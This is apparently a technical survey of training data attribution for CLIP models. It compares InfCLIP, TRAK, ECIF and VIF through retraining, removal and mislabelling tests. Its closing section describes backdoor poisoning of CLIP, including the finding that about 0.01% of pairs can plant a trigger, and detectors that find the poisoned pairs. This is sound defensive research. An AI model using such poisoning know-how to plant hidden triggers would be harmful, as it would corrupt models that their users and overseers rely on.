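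The tables don't show variation across repeated runs, but some results suggest it is large. With a projection method called SRHT, lengthening the compressed gradient from 4,096 to 16,384 numbers lowered the medical average from 26.42 to 24.61, although a longer projection should preserve the scores better. Varying $\alpha$ gave 25.92 at 0.2, 25.66 at 0.4, about 27 at 0.6 and 0.8, and 26.07 at 1, where $M$ contains almost no curvature. Scores on individual tasks vary much more. On two tasks about amyloid deposits in brain tissue, the model trained on CHIPS's 10% scored 88% and 12%, while the model trained on a random 10% scored 20% and 68%.

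The most persuasive result is that the scores transfer between models. Zhuang and colleagues reused the scores from one model to choose 10% of the data for seven starting models of different sizes and training histories. CHIPS had the best medical average in all seven, which would be unlikely if it were no better than the alternatives. It beat random selection by 2.25 points on the model used for scoring, but by only 0.18 to 0.99 points on the others.

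Scoring the pool took about $5.1\times10^{16}$ operations, 3% fewer than TracIn. This count includes the projection heads and the similarity matrices but excludes running the encoders over 24 million pairs, which probably takes many more operations.

### How InfCLIP avoids gradients

InfCLIP, the method of Ki and Chung, needs only the embeddings from a trained CLIP model. It starts from the sum of a pair's two matching probabilities, $s_i = p_{ii} + q_{ii}$. For a training pair $i$ and a target pair $t$, the quantity to approximate is

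$$\nabla s_i \cdot \nabla s_t.$$

This is TracIn's gradient product with matching probabilities in place of losses.

The gradient of $p_{ii}$ with respect to the image embedding $u_i$ is $\frac{1}{\tau}p_{ii}\bar v_i$, where

$$\bar v_i = v_i - \sum_k p_{ik}v_k, \qquad \bar u_i = u_i - \sum_k q_{ki}u_k.$$

The *centred* caption $\bar v_i$ is the pair's caption minus the average caption the model predicts for the image. Likewise, the centred image $\bar u_i$ is the pair's image minus the average image the model predicts for the caption.

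To get from embeddings to parameters, the exact calculation needs the Jacobian $J_i$, the matrix of derivatives of $u_i$ with respect to every parameter of the image encoder. In the part of the product that comes from $p_{ii}$ and $p_{tt}$, the image encoder contributes

$$\frac{p_{ii}\,p_{tt}}{\tau^2}\;\bar v_i^\top J_i J_t^\top \bar v_t.$$

The matrix $J_iJ_t^\top$ describes how a parameter change that moves image $i$ also moves image $t$. Ki and Chung replace it with a single number, the similarity of the two images:

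$$J_i J_t^\top \approx (u_i^\top u_t)\, I.$$

This assumes that moving image $i$ moves image $t$ in the same direction, by an amount proportional to their similarity. No Jacobian remains. Each $s$ is a sum of two probabilities, so the product has four terms, and the text encoder contributes the same four again:

$$\begin{aligned}
I(i,t) = \frac{2}{\tau^2}\Big[\,& p_{ii}p_{tt}\,(u_i^\top u_t)(\bar v_i^\top \bar v_t) + p_{ii}q_{tt}\,(u_i^\top \bar u_t)(\bar v_i^\top v_t)\\
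&+ q_{ii}p_{tt}\,(\bar u_i^\top u_t)(v_i^\top \bar v_t) + q_{ii}q_{tt}\,(\bar u_i^\top \bar u_t)(v_i^\top v_t)\Big].
\end{aligned}$$

Neural tangent kernel theory gives the approximation some support. Under certain assumptions, products such as $J_iJ_t^\top$ approach a scalar multiple of the identity matrix in very wide networks. Using the similarity of the learned embeddings as that scalar is a further assumption. Ki and Chung also give a second derivation, which restricts the gradients to the projection heads. For a linear layer, the product is the identity multiplied by the similarity of the encoder outputs before projection. They observe that the projections roughly preserve these similarities. On this reading, InfCLIP is a gradient product over almost the same parameters as CHIPS, without any correction for curvature. It also leaves out the pair's role as a negative.

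For data selection, Ki and Chung represent each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes by an average image embedding and an average caption embedding. A training pair's score is its highest $I(i,t)$ over all classes. A pair that helps with one class can therefore score highly even if it harms many others.

Once the embeddings had been computed, scoring the roughly three million pairs in the CC3M dataset took between 15 and 31 seconds on one GPU. At the fastest rate, 400 million pairs would take a little over half an hour.

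### Why InfCLIP raises the temperature

The pretrained model that supplies the embeddings has a temperature of 0.01, which is almost too low for the formula to work. If an image has similarity 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with each of 999 others, the model gives the right caption a probability of 99.9998% at $\tau=0.01$. The expected caption is then almost identical to the actual one, so $\bar v_i$ and the terms that contain it are close to zero. Ki and Chung therefore compute the scores at $\tau=0.1$, where the same caption gets a probability of only 0.7% and $\bar v_i$ is far from zero.

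They compare the effect to looking at an earlier, less confident stage of training. The comparison is loose, because the model's embeddings would also be different at an earlier stage. They report that the ranking is stable for temperatures between about 0.05 and 0.2, which excludes the model's own temperature.

Raising the temperature also changes which pairs can score highly. In the same batch, a mismatched pair with similarity 0.10 would have a matching probability of about 0.1%, a seventh of the well-matched pair's. Since $p_{ii}$ multiplies the score, this reduces the mismatched pair's score relative to the well-matched pair's. In actual training, at $\tau=0.01$, the mismatched pair instead has a large gradient, while the well-matched one has almost none. Favoring well-matched pairs makes InfCLIP useful for filtering out noise, but it is a serious drawback for tracing harm from badly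 captioned images.

### Alignment, relevance and uniqueness as factors

Earlier selection methods scored pairs on separate criteria and then combined the scores by hand. *CLIPLoss and Norm-Based Data Selection Methods for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, for example, proposes one score for how well an image and its caption match relative to others in the batch and another, NormSim, for how similar a pair is to the target data. In InfCLIP, these criteria appear as factors in each term.

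The probabilities $p_{ii}$ and $q_{ii}$ measure *alignment*, the quality of the match. Similarities such as $u_i^\top u_t$ measure *relevance* to the target. The length of $\bar v_i$ measures *uniqueness*, because a caption that resembles many others lies close to the expected caption. The factors are multiplied, so a high score usually requires all three.

Ki and Chung checked this on CC3M by computing rank correlations with existing measures. Their uniqueness measure adds up the distances from a caption to its nearest neighbours.

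| Factor | Existing measure | Correlation of the factor with the measure | Correlation of the full InfCLIP score with the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_{ii}$ | CLIP score | 0.921 | 0.683 |
| Cosine of $\bar u_i$ and $\bar u_t$ | NormSim | 0.554 | 0.253 |
| Length of $\bar v_i$ | Uniqueness of the caption | 0.906 | 0.431 |

The link with alignment comes partly from the raised temperature, which makes $p_{ii}$ rise smoothly with the CLIP score instead of jumping to nearly 1. Alignment also dominates the final ranking, while relevance to the target is the factor most weakly related to that ranking. To trace a particular behaviour, one would want relevance to the target to matter most.

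### Agreement with TracIn and group Shapley values

Ki and Chung describe InfCLIP as a data-valuation score inspired by influence, but "not designed to explicitly approximate classical influence scores". They still compare it with two established measures and report strong positive correlations with both, especially among high-scoring pairs. They show these correlations in scatter plots without giving coefficients, so it is hard to judge how strong the agreement is or how far it weakens among low-scoring pairs.

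InfCLIP's agreement with TracIn suggests that replacing Jacobians with similarities leaves the top of the ranking largely intact. It doesn't show that either score predicts how the model would change if a pair were left out of training. Both scores are gradient products without curvature terms, and for CLIP both use only a pair's own matching terms, so they could agree closely and still share the same errors.

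The Shapley comparison is closer to a causal test because it involves training models. A Shapley value is the average change in a model's performance when an example, or a group of examples, is added to a randomly chosen subset of the data. Computing it for each pair would take far too many training runs, so Ki and Chung sorted CC3M by InfCLIP score, split the list into 30 groups and estimated a value for each group.

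Sorting by the score being tested makes agreement easy to obtain, because each group holds about 100,000 pairs and differences within a group average out. If a group's value were the average of its members' values, a correlation of 0.05 between InfCLIP and the true values of individual pairs would produce a correlation above 0.99 between the group averages. The comparison gives good evidence that large high-scoring groups are more useful than large low-scoring ones, but almost no information about individual pairs.

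### What data selection can show

Ki and Chung trained models from scratch on the 30% of CC3M that InfCLIP scored highest and reached 17.07% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over three runs that varied by less than a tenth of a point. A random 30% gave 9.31%, and the full dataset gave 16.37% with the same number of training steps. On image-text retrieval, however, selecting by plain CLIP score did better than InfCLIP at every subset size from 20% upwards.

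Changing the target also changes the scores enough to affect what the model learns, at least for groups of about 300,000 pairs. When Ki and Chung added samples from VOC2007, a set of photographs of common objects, to the target and trained on the top-scoring 10% of pairs, accuracy on VOC2007 rose from 16.04% to 25.41%, while ImageNet accuracy stayed about the same. In a separate test, removing the highest-scoring pairs damaged the model more than removing random ones.

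Selection experiments measure the average usefulness of a large group, so a method can do well on them without identifying causes. Plain CLIP score contains no information about the target, yet on CC3M it selected much better training data for ImageNet than random selection did. Random selection can also be hard to beat. *Differential-informed Sample Selection Accelerates Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) found it a strong baseline for training CLIP on small shares of CC3M when examples are chosen batch by batch during training. *Data Selection for Fine-tuning Vision Language Models via Cross Modal Alignment Trajectories* reports that no earlier method consistently beat random selection for fine-tuning large vision-language models.

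Suppose we want to explain why a model links women with nursing. InfCLIP would probably give high scores to clear, accurately captioned photographs of women nurses because they are well aligned and relevant, even if thousands of similar pairs made each one redundant. Like CHIPS, it would miss the direct effect of the surgeon pair in the earlier example, which acts as a negative for the nurse photograph. Ki and Chung's experiments also used embeddings from a different model, trained on different data, so the scores partly reflect that model's associations. Ki and Chung warn that InfCLIP may inherit or amplify its biases.

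The scores that take less compute are better suited to narrowing the search. One could replace CHIPS's target gradient with the gradient of the "nurse" against "doctor" margin, drop the two weights and rank the whole dataset. A more exact method such as VIF could then rescore the top million pairs and a random sample, which would help show what the shortlist missed. Pairs that matter mainly as negatives would need a separate search, for example among images and captions that the model often confuses with the ones in question.

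## Tests that remove training pairs and retrain

Attribution scores predict how a model would change if it were trained on different data. *Counterfactual retraining* tests these predictions directly by removing the pairs a method ranks highest, retraining the model and measuring its output. Researchers have tested TRAK, ECIF and InfCLIP this way on CLIP models. TRAK has the best results, though only on a small dataset. Removing the pairs ECIF picked hardly changed accuracy. Removing InfCLIP's top pairs badly damaged the model, but simpler scores might have found many of the same pairs.

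### How a removal test works

The test starts from one output, such as the similarity between a photograph and its caption. The experimenter scores every training pair for its effect on that output, deletes the $k$ highest-scoring pairs, and trains a model from scratch on the rest. Because two runs on identical data can differ, the experimenter repeats the training with several random seeds and averages the results.

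A fall in the output is hard to interpret without two controls. The first removes the same number of pairs at random, which shows how much of the fall comes from having less data. The second removes the target's nearest neighbours, the training pairs whose embeddings are most similar to its own. If that lowers the output just as much, a simple similarity search would have worked as well as the influence estimates, with far less computation.

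Removing a group of pairs can also have a different effect from removing its members one at a time. A method that correctly estimates leave-one-out effects will rank a set of near-copies low, even if they matter a great deal as a group. A test that removes groups can therefore give a low score to a method that estimates the effects of single pairs correctly.

### The linear datamodeling score

A removal test examines only the top of a ranking. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced along with TRAK, tests all the scores together. The experimenter draws $M$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training set, all of the same size, and trains a model on each. If $r_i$ is the attribution score of pair $i$, the predicted output for a subset is the sum of its members' scores:

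$$g(S)=\sum_{i\in S} r_i.$$

Writing $f(S)$ for the actual output of a model trained on $S$, the LDS is the rank correlation between the two lists:

$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\big(\,[f(S_1),\dots,f(S_M)],\;[g(S_1),\dots,g(S_M)]\,\big).$$

Suppose pairs A, B and C have scores of 3, 1 and $-2$. The predictions are 4 for training on A and B, 1 for A and C, and $-1$ for B and C. If the trained models' outputs are 0.31, 0.27 and 0.28, the predicted ranking has the best subset right but the other two in the wrong order, so the LDS is 0.5. The correlations reported earlier for TRAK, such as 0.499 on cats and dogs, are LDS values.

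Nobody seems to have published an LDS for CLIP. Park and colleagues computed it for image classifiers and a language model, but tested CLIP only by removing training pairs. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), a paper on attribution for image generators, rejects the LDS partly because of the compute it requires. Training even one minimally usable text-to-image model on MS COCO takes about eight GPU-days.

Compute is a weaker reason to skip the LDS for CLIP models trained on COCO. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 models are enough for an LDS, and these can be reused for every target because the subsets are random. A removal test needs new models for each target. Their removal test used 100 targets, ten retrainings and three methods, or 3,000 models for a single value of $k$. A careful LDS also needs repeated runs, though. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024)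 trains on each subset 20 times for CIFAR-10 and five times for its language tasks.

The LDS can also miss effects that a removal test would find. Suppose 400 pairs teach a model an association, and the model keeps it as long as it sees at least 100 of them. A random half of the data will contain about 200 of these pairs, and almost never fewer than 170. The association survives in every subset, so the LDS cannot show whether a method has found the 400 pairs, but a test that deletes all of them can. *Concept-TRAK* raises a similar objection about common attributes such as eyeglasses, which appear in more than half the images of one face dataset.

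Another limitation comes from adding up the scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that training sets with different joint effects can produce identical individual scores. For example, an output might need either one of two pairs, or it might need both. Each pair has a Shapley value of one half in both cases, but deleting one pair has no effect in the first case and removes the output in the second. The same problem arises in CLIP when several wrong captions contribute to the same denominator.

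### TRAK on MS COCO

Park and colleagues trained CLIP models on COCO with a ResNet-50 as the image encoder, and chose 100 target pairs at random from the validation set. For each target they removed the training pairs with the highest scores, retrained ten times and measured how far the similarity between the target's image and caption fell. Removing 400 pairs, less than 0.5% of the training set, had the following effects:

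| How the 400 pairs were chosen | Average fall in the target's similarity |
|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.36 |
| Nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space | 0.11 |
| TracIn | no significant change |

Park and colleagues rescaled the similarities, so 0.36 is a little over a third of the gap between the dataset's 5th and 95th percentiles.

This is the best causal evidence so far that an attribution method works on CLIP. Averaged over 100 targets, the effect is more than three times that of removing nearest neighbours. The comparison doesn't include removing random pairs, but the TracIn result suggests that losing 400 pairs does little harm by itself.

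The examples also show how influence differs from resemblance. One target's nearest neighbour, a picture of a polar bear, had a negative TRAK score, meaning that it weakened the target's match. Another target showed giraffes, but its caption did not mention them. Its nearest neighbours all showed giraffes, whereas the training pairs that TRAK ranked highest had captions containing "a couple of animals", often with pictures of other animals. This is plausible because the model had to learn what the phrase describes to match the caption.

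Park and colleagues found a similar difference in a language model they fine-tuned on short texts stating facts. Removing the texts that TRAK ranked highest for a set of questions lowered accuracy on those questions by 34%, while removing the texts annotated as stating the relevant facts lowered it by only 12%. If CLIP behaves similarly, the pairs that show an association most openly may not be the ones whose removal would weaken it most.

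The COCO test does not check the order of the pairs within the 400, or whether removing pairs with negative scores strengthens the match. It also does not measure how specific the damage is, since results are reported only for the target and not for, say, similar photographs with other captions. TRAK's scores omit most of a pair's role as a negative example. A method that includes this role might find a more damaging set of 400, but nobody appears to have run VIF or ECIF on the same test.

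### ECIF on fine-tuned models

*Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* tests ECIF by fine-tuning a pretrained CLIP model, ViT-B/16. The experiments use only a few examples per class and train with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They remove either a random 10% of the fine-tuning data or the 10% that is most valuable or most harmful according to ECIF, then repeat the fine-tuning with three seeds. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained models in per cent.

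| Data removed | Aircraft | Food101 | Flowers102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.07 ± 0.29 | 84.93 ± 0.17 | 68.16 ± 0.22 |
| Valuable | 22.93 ± 0.33 | 84.80 ± 0.16 | 68.23 ± 0.33 |
| Harmful | 23.50 ± 0.11 | 84.83 ± 0.05 | 68.00 ± 0.16 |

If ECIF ranked the data well, removing valuable examples should lower accuracy more than random removal does, and removing harmful ones should raise it. On Food101 the three accuracies are within 0.13 points of each other, which is less than the spread between runs. On Flowers102 the order is reversed. Only Aircraft shows the expected order, with valuable and random removal 0.14 points apart. The table does not support the preprint's claim that accuracy is "significantly lower" after removing valuable data than after random removal.

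The same experiment compares retraining with a shortcut that adds ECIF's estimated parameter change to the original model. For random removal on Food101, the edited model reached 84.87% and the retrained model 84.93%. This close match is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate, because removing 10% of the data makes so little difference that the unedited model would probably match retraining almost as well.

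Larger removals support ECIF slightly better. Removing up to 30% of the most valuable Food101 data lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 84.1%, while removing 30% at random raised it. The preprint reports that removing 10% of the harmful data raised accuracy by about 1%, but this is hard to reconcile with the table, where the figure for harmful removal is slightly below that for random removal.

The runtimes are inconsistent too. For Food101, the preprint gives 291.80 for retraining and 29.12 for ECIF, labelled as seconds in the table but as minutes in the text. These figures imply a 90% reduction in runtime, but the text gives 40–50%. The ICLR slides give the same accuracies but runtimes of 875.4 and 436.8 seconds, a reduction of about half. ECIF is faster than retraining in every version, but how much faster is unclear.

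Average accuracy may be the wrong measure for this test. The model could already recognise most of the foods and flowers before fine-tuning, and the remaining 90% of the examples probably taught it much the same things. Tracking individual errors, as Park and colleagues tracked individual matches, would make an effect of ECIF easier to detect. The test would still reveal little about associations learned in pretraining, because the pretraining data stay the same.

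### InfCLIP on CC3M

In a much larger test, Ki and Chung ranked the roughly three million pairs of CC3M by InfCLIP score with ImageNet as the target, removed the highest-scoring pairs and trained CLIP models from scratch on the rest. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet in per cent.

| Share removed | By InfCLIP score | By CLIP score | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.37 | 16.37 | 16.37 |
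| 1% | 14.93 | 16.05 | 15.87 |
| 3% | 13.26 | 15.94 | 15.69 |
| 5% | 12.03 | 15.41 | 15.55 |
| 10% | 9.17 | 14.85 | 15.04 |
| 20% | 6.17 | 12.93 | 14.58 |

Removing the 10% of training pairs that InfCLIP ranked highest lowered performance by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for a random 10%. Removing the pairs with the highest CLIP scores lowered it about as much as random removal until the share of pairs removed reached 20%, so a good match between image and caption does not by itself make a pair important.

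Ki and Chung do not give the spread between runs for this table. Removing a random 1% of the training pairs seems to lower the score by half a point, while removing another 9% lowers it by only 0.8 points more, which suggests noise of a few tenths of a point. The gap at 10% is far too large to come from noise of that size.

The removal test lacks a control that removes the training pairs whose images are most similar to ImageNet's. InfCLIP gives high scores to clear, well-captioned pictures of things in ImageNet's classes. Removing nearly 300,000 such pictures should make a model worse at recognising those classes, whatever method is used to find them. Ki and Chung did choose training data by image similarity to ImageNet. Training on the top 30% gave 11.33% accuracy, compared with 17.07% for InfCLIP's choice and 9.31% for a random one. InfCLIP therefore does more than find similar images,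 but this comparison does not measure how much removing the most similar images would lower accuracy.

Another of their experiments comes closer to attribution. They used InfCLIP to find the most influential neighbours of each of 1,000 random training pairs. Removing the neighbours lowered the similarity between the 1,000 images and their captions far more than removing the 1,000 pairs themselves. One would expect this if CLIP learns most matches from many related pairs. However, the set of neighbours can be up to ten times as large as the original set, and the experiment has no control that removes nearest neighbours or random pairs instead. The formula also does not exclude a pair from its own list of neighbours. If the code doesn't either, removing the neighbours would also remove many of the original pairs.

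### Retraining noise

All these tests remove groups of pairs because the effect of one pair is usually too small to detect. If removing one pair changes an output by a hundredth of the output's standard deviation between training runs, detecting the change with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take about 157,000 runs with the pair and as many without it. If 400 pairs each have an effect of that size and the effects add up, removing them all changes the output by four standard deviations, which a few runs are enough to detect.

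Deng, Tang and Ma compared VIF with leave-one-out retraining on small problems. To measure the noise in retraining, they repeated all of it with different seeds and checked how well the two sets of results agreed.

| Task and dataset | Correlation of VIF with retraining | Correlation of two retrainings |
|---|---|---|
| Survival analysis, METABRIC | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Survival analysis, SUPPORT | 0.943 | 0.955 |
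| Contrastive node embedding, Karate | 0.407 | 0.419 |
| Ranking, Mediamill | 0.823 | 0.999 |
| Ranking, Delicious | 0.906 | 0.999 |

The Karate test is the only one with a contrastive loss. It uses a network of friendships among 34 members of a karate club, and the model learns an embedding for each member from random walks through the network. Deng, Tang and Ma attribute the low correlations to the randomness of these walks, and treat 0.419 as an upper limit that VIF almost reaches.

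But a good prediction can correlate with one retraining more strongly than two retrainings correlate with each other. If the noise in the two retrainings is independent and equally large, a perfect estimate of the average effect would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.419}\approx0.65$ with a single retraining. By the same reasoning, VIF's correlation with the average effect would be about $0.407/0.65\approx0.63$, which is still well short of perfect. Averaging ten retrainings would raise the 0.65 limit to about 0.94 and make the comparison much more informative.

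The ranking tasks show VIF's own errors more clearly, because two retrainings there agree almost exactly. The correlation of 0.823 must therefore fall short of 1 because of the approximation rather than retraining noise, even though the model is linear. CLIP would probably have both approximation error and retraining noise, because its network is far from linear and its batches change from run to run.

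### Attribution over many training runs

To address the noise, Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose predicting the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. The influence of an example is then the difference between the distributions with and without it. One can measure this difference by the change in mean or variance, or by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

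These measures can pick out different examples. Suppose removing a pair leaves the average similarity between an image and its caption at 0.30, but individual runs now range from 0.20 to 0.40 instead of from 0.28 to 0.32. The pair has no influence on the mean but a large influence on the variance. This matters to someone who trains only one model, because that run could now turn out badly. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the example with the largest effect on the mean was different from the one with the largest effect on the distribution.

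They also argue that leave-one-out prediction is "not broken, just noisy". In their experiment, predictions for individual runs barely correlated with the results of retraining, but predicted and actual effects agreed closely when averaged over many seeds. This suggests that some earlier failures of attribution methods came from testing against too few runs.

Even with a fixed random seed, small changes early in training can lead to quite different parameters, and deleting one example can shift all the later ones into different batches. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by removing the 5,000 images with the worst estimated effect on validation loss. Accuracy improved more when they averaged the estimates over ten models than when they used a single model, even when that model was retrained with the same seed. The case for averaging is stronger for CLIP, because a shifted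 batch also changes the mismatched images and captions that each pair is compared against.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what influence functions estimate. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) summarises work showing that practical versions can track a quantity other than the leave-one-out effect, and that this quantity is meaningful even when it differs from that effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer another interpretation, proving without assuming a convex loss that, under certain conditions, influence functions are the limit of differentiating through a long training run. The proof as it stands does not cover CLIP's loss, because it uses a loss with one term per example.

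An average over runs is also unsuitable for questions about one particular model. For example, a company investigating an error in a released CLIP model wants to know how the training data affected that model. *MAGIC* (2025) calls this *single-model* attribution, which means estimating how the model would have changed if the data had been weighted differently but the randomness of the run had stayed the same. Doing this for CLIP would require the original starting parameters and the exact order of the batches, which outsiders rarely have.

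### Memorisation of single pairs

Studies of memorisation test single pairs more directly, by measuring how much training on a pair changes the model's handling of that pair. *Captured by Captions* compares models trained with and without the pair. For each model, it takes the similarity between the image and its caption, then subtracts the image's average similarity to unrelated captions and the caption's average similarity to unrelated images.

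Training two models for every pair would be impractical, so the experiments hold out many pairs at once. One model trains on a shared part of COCO plus a set of candidates, and the other on the shared part plus an equal number of different pairs. The score for one candidate therefore includes the effect of losing all the other candidates. If two candidates are near-copies, both will look more memorised than they are. The number of pairs held out may have little effect on the average score, however. When Wang, Boenisch and colleagues (2026) extended the score to models that also handle audio or video in *MultiMem*, holding out 1,500 samples instead of 500 changed the average only from 0.405 to 0.409.

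*Captured by Captions* found that pairs with wrong captions were memorised most strongly, followed by pairs with unusual images. One experiment gave 500 of 5,000 candidate pairs incorrect or imprecise captions. Their memorisation score averaged 0.586, against 0.440 for the others. A plausible explanation is that the model can learn a correct match from related pairs, but can learn a wrong one only from the pair itself. The text encoder contributed more to memorisation than the image encoder, and removing strongly memorised pairs from the training data improved the model's performance on new data.

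Wang and colleagues found that the most memorised samples were those whose image and caption were unrelated, rather than those whose caption was merely inaccurate. Fine-tuning models without the most memorised samples, or adding noise to those samples during training, reduced memorisation by up to 20% and raised zero-shot accuracy by up to 10%.

Ki and Chung's results fit the same explanation. They divided a million CC3M pairs into ten groups, trained a model without each group and computed memorisation scores from the results. The scores had a rank correlation of $-0.60$ with a version of InfCLIP that measures how strongly a pair interacts with its closest neighbours in the training set. Pairs with more support from similar pairs tended to be memorised less.

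This limits what memorisation scores can reveal about a widespread association. If thousands of captioned photographs link women with nursing, each pair is well supported by the others and should have a low score. The score also measures only a pair's effect on itself. It works well for finding odd or badly captioned pairs, but a pair with a low score can still help teach the model a stereotype.

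### From small models to large ones

Park and colleagues' COCO test is impractical at the scale of OpenAI's CLIP. The largest Vision Transformer in that series took 12 days to train, so retraining it ten times for a single target would take four months. One alternative is to compute scores on small models and hope that the same data influence large ones.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, provide the most direct evidence for this, though in language models rather than CLIP. They trained models of different sizes on ten data sources and selections. The losses of a 57-million-parameter model rose and fell across these datasets much like those of a 760-million-parameter model, which took 175 times as much compute to train. This held even on tasks where the small model did no better than guessing. The agreement was weaker for the smallest models and for individual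 questions on one of the reading tests.

Khaddaj and colleagues also computed TRAK scores on small image classifiers and used them to predict the outputs of a large one. On ImageNet, scores from models 1,000 times smaller had an LDS of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for scores from the large model itself. The small models' scores were almost as accurate, but both values are low, which the researchers put down to the attribution methods and the randomness of training.

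These image experiments compared small and large classifiers on the same dataset, but moving from COCO to web-scale CLIP also means thousands of times as many pairs, much more repetition and far larger batches. The 400 pairs that Park and colleagues removed were just under 0.5% of COCO. The same share of 400 million pairs would be about two million, and nobody knows whether the number of pairs behind an association grows in proportion to the dataset, faster or slower. Larger batches also contain more hard negatives, so a pair that rarely shares a batch with a close competitor in COCO may share every batch with several at web scale.

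Zhuang and colleagues' selection scores carried over between CLIP models, but their advantage over random selection was usually smaller on models that had not produced the scores. A direct test of attribution could use datasets between these extremes. One could score the pairs of CC3M with a small CLIP model, remove the top few thousand for a chosen output, and retrain both the small model and a much larger one. Repeating this on CC12M, which has about four times as many pairs, would show whether larger datasets require removing more pairs.

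## Tests with deliberately mislabelled or poisoned pairs

Retraining tests take a lot of computation, partly because nobody knows beforehand which pairs cause a behaviour. Researchers can instead create a known cause by corrupting some of the training pairs. They then train a model on the altered dataset and check how many of the corrupted pairs an influence method finds. A single training run can test the method's scores for every pair in the dataset.

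### How to score a search for known faults

*Precision* is the share of flagged pairs that are faulty, and *recall* is the share of faulty pairs that the method flags. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 pairs have wrong captions. If a method flags 500 pairs and 400 of them have wrong captions, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. Flagging more pairs raises recall but usually lowers precision. Many studies therefore report the AUC, the probability that a random faulty pair ranks above a random sound one. Random scores give an AUC of 50%.

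An influence score also needs an output to explain. If no failure has been found yet, the usual choice is *self-influence*, which measures how training on a pair affects the way the model handles that same pair. Faulty pairs should have high self-influence because few other pairs train the model toward the same wrong match. Garima and colleagues ranked images by self-influence to search CIFAR-10 for wrong labels.

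### Mislabelled pairs

The preprint that introduced ECIF, *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function*, includes a test of this kind. The experiments gave 10–30% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, wrong labels and fine-tuned CLIP on them. According to the text, the eight highest-ranked pairs were all mislabelled. (The captions of the figures refer to the top ten.)

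With 20% of labels wrong, eight random pairs would all be mislabelled only about once in 390,000 draws, so the top of the ranking is clearly better than chance. But eight successes out of eight are also compatible with a precision of only about 70%, and they provide almost no information about recall. If the experiment used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 10,000 labels were wrong, and the eight examples are 0.08% of them. The test also has no baseline. A pretrained CLIP model can already distinguish cats from lorries, so ranking the pairs by CLIP score alone might have worked just as well.

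It is also unclear which score produced the ranking. The preprint describes one version that uses the loss on trusted examples and another, a form of self-influence, that uses the CLIP score of the pair being examined. The main text selects the most negative scores, but the appendix selects the most positive.

A further experiment used real labelling errors. ANIMAL-10N contains photographs of easily confused animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs, and about 6.4% of its labels are wrong. Removing the data that ECIF rated most harmful gave an accuracy more than 10% higher than random removal, as long as less than 40% of the data was removed. ECIF also beat CLIP score. This is more useful evidence, but it does not measure error detection, because when 20% of the data is removed, at least two thirds of the removed images must have had correct labels.

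Ki and Chung ran a much larger test on a million pairs from CC3M, shuffling the captions among a randomly chosen tenth of them. They ranked all the pairs by Self-InfCLIP, which adds up a pair's ten highest InfCLIP scores with pairs in the training set, and flagged the lowest-scoring ones as noise. Self-InfCLIP found more of the shuffled pairs than either CLIP score or the memorisation score from *Captured by Captions*. Ki and Chung plot these results as curves but don't give numbers, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

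Self-InfCLIP depends on a pair's interactions with other pairs, so it does not measure self-influence in the usual sense. Each term in the score multiplies the similarity of two images by the similarity of their captions. Ki and Chung compute the score at a temperature of 1, where a caption with similarity 0.30 gets only 1.2 times the probability of one with similarity 0.10, so the matching probabilities hardly affect the ranking. A pair therefore gets a high score mainly when other pairs have both a similar image and a similar caption. A photograph of a dog captioned "a sailing boat" resembles many other pairs in its image and many in its caption, but few or none in both.

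This makes Self-InfCLIP closer to an outlier detector than to an estimate of how a pair affected a model, especially since the embeddings came from a model that had never trained on the shuffled pairs. An outlier detector is still useful for cleaning a dataset. *Theoretical Guarantees and Training Dynamics of Contrastive Learning* proves, for a simplified pair of encoders, that mismatched pairs mix separate features together and make the model generalise worse. But randomly shuffled captions are easy to detect, and real web captions are more often incomplete or slightly wrong. CC3M also has mismatches of its own, which count as false alarms in this test even when the method is right to flag them.

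### Poisoned pairs as outliers

A *backdoor* is a hidden link between a visual trigger and a wrong meaning, which an attacker plants by adding poisoned pairs to the training data. The model handles ordinary images normally but matches images containing the trigger with the attacker's chosen concept. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that poisoning 0.01% of CLIP's training data can be enough, whereas attacks on supervised classifiers generally need 1–10%. Their copy of CC3M had 2.3 million pairs because many links had expired, so 0.01% is about 230 pairs.

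Huang and colleagues trained CLIP on poisoned data and found that the model grouped the poisoned images far from all the others because they shared a trigger. About 0.01% of the pairs were poisoned, so a random batch of 2,048 pairs contains only 0.2 poisoned ones on average. The nearest neighbours of a poisoned image in the batch are therefore almost always clean, and they are unusually far away.

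Standard outlier detectors measure exactly this. Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from an image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, where Huang and colleagues use $k=16$. The simplest detector flags images with a large $d_k(q)$. Another, the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), compares this distance with the same distance for each of the neighbours:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\,\in\,\mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}.$$

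If $d_k$ is 0.9 for an image and 0.6 for all its neighbours, the image scores 1.5. A refinement called DAO raises each ratio to a power that reflects how many dimensions the data locally fill.

The table gives the lowest and highest AUC, in per cent, over ten attacks on each of two image encoders.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 28–64 | 24–65 |
| Cognitive Distillation | 49–100 | 8–96 |
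| SafeCLIP's detector | 46–86 | 44–92 |
| Distance to the 16th neighbour | 97–100 | 69–100 |
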